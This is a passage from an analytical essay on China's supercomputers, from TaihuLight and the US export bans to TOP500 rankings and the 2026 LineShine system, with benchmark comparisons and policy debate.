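Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories, who created HPCG with Dongarra, told The Next Platform that Linpack and HPCG were like a pair of bookends and that neither was enough alone. The prize entries all fall between the two benchmarks, far from either. A buyer would have expected too much of TaihuLight from Linpack alone, and HPCG alone would not have shown what skilled teams could get from it.

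The slowest of the three finalists won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize. It used an implicit method, which solves a large system of equations at every step of the simulation. The other two used explicit methods, which calculate the next state directly from the current one. An implicit method can take longer steps through simulated time, but it is much harder to spread over millions of cores. The developers raised the solver's speed from about 1.5 petaflop/s in June to 7.95 petaflop/s on more than 10.5 million cores by November. The award was the first Gordon Bell Prize for a Chinese team, as Business Standard reported in *Chinese supercomputer project wins top int'l prize* (2016).

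Another Chinese team won the prize in 2017 for simulating the 1976 Tangshan earthquake at 18.9 petaflop/s (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2017). The simulation built on AWP-ODC, an earthquake code that originated with Kim Olsen, a professor at San Diego State University. The prize is therefore better evidence of Chinese skill in adapting software to an awkward machine than of independence from foreign software.

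The team adapted the program considerably. Yang and Fu (2018) explain in *Application software beyond exascale* that it stored 16 bits of each 32-bit number, which doubled the largest problem that would fit in memory and raised the speed by a further 24 per cent. With half the memory bandwidth, the program then matched the efficiency of an earlier version on Titan.

Yang and Fu also report many early complaints about the missing caches, but say that users came to see the local memory as a suitable design once they had rewritten their programs and seen the gains. Both worked at the Wuxi centre, which Yang directed, so they may have been inclined towards this view. The designers evidently saw room for improvement. Slides from the SC21 supercomputing conference show that the next Sunway chip had four times as much local memory per computing core, and that part of it could serve as an ordinary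 data cache.

### Whether the export ban produced TaihuLight

Many people have said that the United States prompted China to build TaihuLight by banning Intel's chips from Chinese centres in 2015. Dongarra came close to saying this in an interview with SC16 (2016), the blog of that year's supercomputing conference. He said that after the Commerce Department blocked the exports, China "invested heavily" in research and began to replace Intel's chips with its own designs, and he then went straight on to discuss TaihuLight's processor. Rupp thought that the embargo had delayed China by a year or two but had also encouraged it to spend money on its own processors.

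The history of the Sunway machines makes this explanation unlikely for TaihuLight. Fu (2017) traces the line back to Sunway-I, which used a commercial chip and ranked 48th in 1998. Its successor, Sunway BlueLight, used a Chinese 16-core processor, the SW1600, and reached 14th place in 2011, more than three years before the ban. The SW26010 was about 22 times as fast as the SW1600 but kept its arrangement of four identical core groups.

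The state had also been paying for this work for years. The 863 Program, the government's main fund for advanced technology, dates to 1986 (Qian, 2016, *China's HPC development in the next 5 years*). It supported both TaihuLight and Tianhe-2 under the five-year plan for 2011 to 2015, according to *Communications of the ACM*. A separate national project for processors and basic software paid for the SW26010.

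The ban is unlikely to have led to TaihuLight's Chinese processor, given the dates. The first 2015 issue of a Chinese computing journal carried a paper, cited by NSA-DOE as a source on TaihuLight, on a processor architecture that mixed two kinds of core. That architecture must have been designed before the Commerce Department published its rule in February. By about the middle of 2015, programmers were working on a pilot system. A processor takes years to design, so NRCPC could not have started from scratch after the ban and had one ready by then. The ban also did not name NRCPC or the Wuxi centre. Feldman concluded in 2016 that the ban had probably not affected TaihuLight's timing, because the machine was already due to get ShenWei chips.

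The ban may still have affected TaihuLight's timing. The machine came into service six months ahead of schedule, and officials may have hurried it along once they knew that Tianhe-2 would not get its upgrade. The ban may also have influenced later machines. In his slides, Dongarra sums up Chinese policy since the ban as "Anything but from the US" and says that the country's first exascale system would use no American chips. But China had a very similar plan by 2011, so the ban gave it another reason to follow an existing policy.

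### The American assessment and Feldman's reply

TaihuLight prompted the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy to hold a meeting in September 2016. About 40 of the roughly 60 participants came from government, ten from industry, and ten from universities and other organizations. Their report, dated 1 December 2016, concluded that China had reached "near-peer status" with the United States. Many participants thought China would be ahead as early as 2020 if American policy did not change.

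The participants insisted that TaihuLight was "not a stunt". Its Linpack score was well above the combined speed of all the Department of Energy's machines, and researchers were using it for serious work. The participants knew about its slow memory and its HPCG score, but thought it effective for many kinds of program if programmers wrote the code in the right way. The prize entries support this assessment. They are much weaker evidence for the claim of near parity between the two countries, which depends on more than one machine.

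Participants from industry warned against misreading China's motives. They said the Chinese researchers they had met saw computing mainly as a way to improve the country by reducing poverty, helping companies design better products and moving the economy beyond cheap manufacturing. The report adds that programs for designing nuclear reactors and jet engines are good proxies for weapons design tools. Both observations can be true, and a list of the programs on a machine would not show which purpose mattered more.

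Many participants worried most about the cost of American machines. American companies sold expensive systems to a small group of customers who wanted their old programs to keep working. China had fewer old programs to protect, so its three competing design teams could try simple cores and new software. If this approach made supercomputers much cheaper, American companies might lose the market, and the US government might have to pay for its own supply of secure machines, much as it pays for warships.

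The participants recommended:

- a surge in government investment lasting about ten years
- several teams to develop new kinds of processor and build working prototypes
- more training, and visas to keep foreign PhD graduates in the country
- simpler research contracts with companies, and updated export controls

They wrote that the existing controls hurt American companies and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". That fits TaihuLight, but not Tianhe-2, whose upgrade arrived three years late.

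Michael Feldman, who edited the TOP500 site's news, thought the report exaggerated the danger. In *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, Feldman (2017) accepted that TaihuLight was a breakthrough and was being used for real research, but expected its lack of memory to limit it severely. He also argued that matching Intel's processors would not be enough for a country to take over the market. American suppliers had competed for years, and most of their customers bought ordinary clusters, which were already cheap and varied. In his view, China had "no magic technology" that would make all of this obsolete within ten years.

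Feldman suspected that some of the alarm might be a way to get more government money. The suspicion is reasonable, since most of the participants worked for agencies that would spend it. But they could still have been right, and their advice on export rules would have cost very little.

Feldman's better argument was that China's economy was growing faster than the American one and would soon match it in size, so it was natural for China to have comparable computers. Neither country could stop the other from building its own, and the United States could still control its own future without being supreme. The report treats the loss of first place as the start of dependence on China, but does not show that one would lead to the other. Most countries in Europe and Asia did depend on American suppliers, but they had no companies of their own comparable to Intel, IBM and NVIDIA.

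Feldman also predicted in March 2017 that three machines on order for the Department of Energy would outperform TaihuLight within 9 to 18 months. Summit, an IBM system with NVIDIA GPUs at Oak Ridge, did so after 15 months. It took first place in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflop/s, ending TaihuLight's lead after four lists. The second machine, Sierra, was still behind TaihuLight with 71.6 petaflop/s, and the third, intended for Argonne National Laboratory, was not in the top ten.

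Summit beat TaihuLight by 31 per cent on Linpack and drew only 8.8 megawatts. On HPCG, it reached 2.93 petaflop/s, six times TaihuLight's 0.48, according to Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018).

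## China's lead in number of systems, its withdrawal from the list and its return in 2026

When Summit took first place in June 2018, China still had far more systems on the list than the United States. It had first passed the United States in number of systems in June 2016, when TaihuLight joined the list. The table gives the counts and, for some lists, each country's share of the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines. The figures come from TOP500's announcements, except those for November 2026, which Xinhua reported.

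| List | Systems in China | Systems in the US | China's share of performance | US share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 41 or 42 | 274 or 275 | – | – |
| June 2013 | 66 | 252 | – | – |
| November 2015 | 109 | 199 | – | – |
| June 2016 | 167 | 165 | largest | – |
| November 2016 | 171 | 171 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 | 35.4% | 29.6% |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | 31.9% | 37.8% |
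| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | – | – |

Each country's share of the list's total performance depends heavily on a few very large machines. In June 2016, TOP500 credited China's lead in performance to TaihuLight and Tianhe-2, which together supplied 22 per cent of the total. The United States regained that lead after Summit and Sierra joined the list, while the number of Chinese systems kept rising.

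### How China led in count and trailed in performance

The November 2019 list, on which China's count peaked, shows how this worked. CDRinfo's *China Extends Lead in Number of TOP500 Supercomputers* (2019), which carries TOP500's figures, gives a total of 1.65 exaflop/s for all 500 systems. The average speeds follow from the shares:

China: 31.9% of 1,650 petaflop/s ≈ 526 petaflop/s, or 2.3 for each of 227 systems

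United States: 37.8% of 1,650 petaflop/s ≈ 624 petaflop/s, or 5.3 for each of 118 systems

Excluding Summit and Sierra from the American total and TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A from the Chinese total leaves about 381 and 372 petaflop/s, respectively. So the American lead in performance came almost entirely from Summit and Sierra, both at national laboratories. China's other 225 systems averaged only 1.65 petaflop/s, not far above the 1.14 needed to get on the list.

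Many of these were similar clusters of ordinary servers at internet, cloud and telecom companies, which the list often leaves unnamed. Three Chinese companies sold most of them. On the November 2019 list, Lenovo had 174 systems, Sugon 71 and Inspur 65. Their combined 310 exceeded the total number of systems in China, so at least 83 were in other countries. Lenovo had grown fastest in an earlier period, from 25 systems in November 2015 to 84 six months later. A little of that growth came from relabelling some old IBM machines after Lenovo bought IBM's standard server business.

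The networks also point to commercial use. In November 2019, 52 per cent of all systems on the list used Ethernet, the usual network in commercial data centres, but supplied only 29 per cent of the list's performance. A company that serves web pages has little need for the fast, expensive networks that weather simulations require. It can still run Linpack on a new cluster before putting it into service, and if it owns thousands of similar servers, it can enter them as several systems instead of one.

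In June 2016, TOP500's editors described China as first "as a user of HPC" (high-performance computing), citing a surge in industrial and research installations. By 2019 they were pointing out that American systems were much larger on average. The 2016 description was generous, since a cluster may never run a scientific program after its Linpack test, but the same objection applies to earlier American counts. In November 2010, according to TOP500, 281 of the 500 systems belonged to commercial and industrial customers, and two American companies, HP and IBM, had sold 273 of those.

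The count was an even worse measure of independence from American technology. In November 2019, 470 of the 500 systems used Intel processors. Since only 30 systems did not, at least 197 of China's 227 systems must have used Intel chips.

### Europe's response

The European Commission focused mostly on the top of the list. In January 2018 it proposed EuroHPC, a programme in which the European Union and its member states would jointly spend about €1 billion on supercomputers and related technology. Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said the EU was lagging in "a tough race" because it had no machine in the top ten. The fastest machine in Europe, Piz Daint, was in Switzerland, outside the EU.

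The Commission argued that Europeans used about a third of the world's supercomputing resources while European industry supplied about 5 per cent. This was a better argument for a European industry than a count of TOP500 systems would have been, because Europe had 105 systems on the list in June 2016.

EuroHPC has since made more progress on the problem Ansip described than on the problem of supply. JUPITER Booster, its machine at Jülich in Germany, reached 1.000 exaflop/s in November 2025, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) called it the first certified exascale system outside the United States. It uses NVIDIA chips. EuroHPC's next two highest-ranked machines, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, ranked 11th and 12th in June 2026 and also use American chips. Europe has climbed the list much as China did in 2010, by designing and buying large systems built around American processors.

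### The Entity List rules of 2019 and 2021

The US government, meanwhile, was extending the export restrictions it had placed on the Tianhe centres in 2015. In June 2019 the Commerce Department added five more Chinese organizations to the Entity List:

- Sugon, the second-largest supplier of systems on the TOP500
- Hygon, a chip company that the rule spells Higon, and two related companies in Chengdu, which made processors based on designs from the American company AMD
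- the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology

The department said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and military customers for its computers. It also said that a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. These grounds were more specific than those it published in 2015.

In April 2021 the department added seven more organizations. Three worked on chips: Phytium, which makes the FeiTeng processors, Sunway Microelectronics, and the Shanghai centre that had designed TaihuLight's SW26010. The other four were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, which brought the number of listed centres to seven. The department said all seven new organizations were involved in building supercomputers used by China's military, for its military modernization or for weapons of mass destruction programmes.

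### Two exascale machines that never appeared

By then China had probably built an exascale computer. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in October 2021 that TaihuLight's successor, OceanLight, had run Linpack that March at 1.05 exaflop/s. It cited a single anonymous source, who also said that Tianhe-3, the next machine in the Tianhe line, had reached about the same speed. China submitted neither result to the TOP500.

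Other evidence also supports the case for OceanLight. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine, using about 41.9 million cores. The team reported 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision, which uses 32 bits for each number, and 4.4 exaflop/s when it mixed 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Neither figure is a Linpack score, because the TOP500 requires 64-bit arithmetic, but the core count can be used to estimate the machine's peak speed. With 390 cores on each chip, it had about 107,500 chips, and at roughly 14 teraflop/s each in 64-bit arithmetic, its peak would be about 1.5 exaflop/s. A Linpack score of 1.05 exaflop/s would be 70 per cent of that, slightly below TaihuLight's 74 per cent. The anonymous figure is therefore quite believable, though the one for Tianhe-3 is harder to check.

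If the March 2021 result is right, OceanLight passed an exaflop/s more than a year before June 2022, when the American machine Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first on the TOP500 to do so. The specialists who warned in 2016 that China might lead by 2020 would then have been wrong by only a few months.

### When the submissions stopped

Sources differ on when China withdrew from the list. Balci (2026) claims in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* that China had submitted no new supercomputer since 2016, while Jon Peddie Research (2026) says it had submitted no Linpack result since 2019. Tom's Hardware says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and TechSpot (2026) dates the withdrawal to 2023.

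China cannot have withdrawn from the list in 2016, because its count rose from 167 systems that June to 227 in November 2019. The 2016 date is more accurate for its largest machines. After TaihuLight, China's only big change near the top was Tianhe-2A, the upgraded Tianhe-2, in June 2018, and no new Chinese system entered the top ten for the next eight years. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are the first machines that China is known, on reasonable evidence, to have finished and kept off the list, which supports 2021 as the date when it began withholding its largest machines.

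China's commercial submissions continued after 2019. By November 2021 a system needed 1.65 petaflop/s to stay on the list, according to *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网. This matched the average speed of China's smaller systems two years earlier, so without new entries China would probably have lost more than half of those systems. It still had 173 systems on the list, so it must have added many in between.

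The steep fall came later, from 162 systems in November 2022 to 134 in June 2023, when the United States passed China with 150. This is why some writers date the withdrawal to 2023. After that, old Chinese clusters fell below the rising entry level, and almost no new systems replaced them. China had 40 systems left by November 2025 and 18 a year later. By the finance site's count, 28 systems dropped out in November 2026. Of these, 14 were in China, 17 were Lenovo machines, and most had Intel processors released between 2017 and 2019.

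China's state laboratories had stopped submitting their best machines by 2021, and its companies largely stopped in 2022 or 2023. The falling number of Chinese systems on the list is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China had in those years.

Tom's Hardware connects the withdrawal to the Entity List rules, and the timing fits. A TOP500 entry makes public who built a machine and which chips it uses. The Commerce Department had named Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 in its 2015 rule and had used Sugon's own publicity against it in 2019, so Chinese institutions had good reason not to publicize their machines. The rules are a weaker explanation for the absence of internet companies, most of which were not on the Entity List and may simply have lost interest. Absences are also not always political. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time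 Around* (2025) notes that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, home of Gropp's Blue Waters project, also boycotts the list.

### LineShine

LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, 22 per cent more than the previous leader, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore. It is housed in the Shenzhen centre that the US government put on the Entity List in 2021. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, who was deputy chief designer of Tianhe-2 when the 2015 ban stopped that machine's upgrade.

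LineShine has no GPUs or other separate accelerators and does all its arithmetic on a 304-core processor called LX2. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes the LX2 as a custom Chinese processor without naming its designer, although TechSpot links the machine to Huawei. The chip uses the instruction set of the British company Arm, so its design is not entirely Chinese. The network, LingQi, is specific to LineShine.

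The listed core count, clock speed and peak together show what kind of processor this is:

13,789,440 cores ÷ 304 = 45,360 processors

2,736 petaflop/s ÷ 45,360 = 60.3 teraflop/s per processor

60,300 gigaflop/s ÷ (304 × 1.55) ≈ 128 operations per core per cycle

A LineShine core does 128 operations per cycle, compared with 8 for a core in Tianhe-2's Xeons or a computing core in TaihuLight. LineShine's designers have put into the main processor the kind of arithmetic power that other builders get from a GPU. The Associated Press (2026) described the system as running on "conventional computer chips", but its cores are far from conventional.

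TOP500 publishes enough figures to compare the two leading machines more fully:

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (exaflop/s) | 2.736 | 2.821 |
| Linpack (exaflop/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Linpack as share of peak | 80% | 64% |
| HPCG (petaflop/s) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| Billion operations per second per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 |

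El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak, but LineShine leads because it reaches a larger share of its peak on Linpack. This may be partly because LineShine, unlike Tianhe-1A, has no separate GPUs to keep supplied with data.

LineShine's first place on HPCG matters more, because TaihuLight never led that test. LineShine reached 0.8 per cent of its peak on HPCG, twice TaihuLight's best figure and somewhat better than El Capitan's 0.6 per cent. Tom's Hardware notes that the chip has high-bandwidth memory, which would explain much of the improvement. Even so, Japan's 2020 Fugaku reached 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG with about a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed.

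LineShine did much worse on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that allows the low-precision arithmetic forbidden in the main ranking. AI training also uses low precision, so HPL-MxP is closer to that kind of work. LineShine came fourth, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier, and only just ahead of JUPITER Booster, which is less than half as fast on Linpack. The lower precision made LineShine 3.6 times as fast, compared with more than nine times for El Capitan.

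There is also some evidence of scientific use. An article on the Chinese news site Guancha, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), reports more than 220 applications, 22 of which run on the whole machine. Those are large numbers for a new machine. One project was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, and that nomination is the only part outsiders have examined.

### How Western observers read it

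Tech Edition's *China regains top position in global supercomputer rankings* quotes Dongarra as telling the *New York Times* that LineShine was "an impressive system" and that China had "upped us" by doing without GPUs.

Others asked why China had submitted it. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition but not by the machine's speed. Experts in the same report, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), thought China wanted credit for its chip design. That seems likely. The Shenzhen centre was already on the Entity List and the machine did not depend on American processors, so publicity carried less risk than it had for Sugon in 2019. China could also choose which machine to show. The Associated Press correctly called the top five the only publicly verified exascale computers, but OceanLight is probably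 an unverified sixth.

Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, dismissed LineShine's title, saying the machine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, submitted their systems.

Microsoft's Eagle is the one hyperscaler machine on the list, and its score gives a rough idea of how large the others would have to be to match LineShine. Eagle, seventh in June 2026, has 14,400 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and scored 561.2 petaflop/s, or about 39 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, matching LineShine would take about 56,000 H100s, or somewhat more, since large machines lose some speed in communication. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that five American companies controlled about 71 per cent of AI computing power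 at the end of 2025. The H100s needed to match LineShine are less than 1 per cent of the 15 million.

Goodrich is therefore probably right, but his claim requires five clusters that could each run Linpack as a single machine, and total capacity does not prove that they exist. Makers of AI hardware are also starting to drop support for 64-bit arithmetic (ServeTheHome, 2026), so a huge cluster of the newest chips might do poorly on Linpack but be far better than LineShine for AI.

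LineShine compares less favourably for AI work. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, only 21st on the main list, reached 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP with about 4,100 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. About 10,000 of those GPUs would match LineShine's score. Tom's Hardware called LineShine a real champion in 64-bit arithmetic but not a leading machine for training AI.

### The November 2026 list

LineShine kept first place in November 2026 with the same score, and the rest of the top ten did not change either. TOP500 (2026) wrote that "No other big system from China was reported". China's return has so far consisted of one very large machine, which supplies 11 per cent of the list's total performance. The country now ranks seventh by number of systems.

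The only new Chinese entry was a cloud system from China Telecom, which uses processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), Hygon's chips had last entered the list in November 2018, seven months before the US government restricted exports to the company. This entry is a small sign that Chinese companies might start submitting systems again, this time with Chinese chips.

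Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the list began, although companies were buying more computing hardware than ever. TOP500's organizers said the growth had moved to AI data centres, most of which never run the Linpack benchmark for the list.
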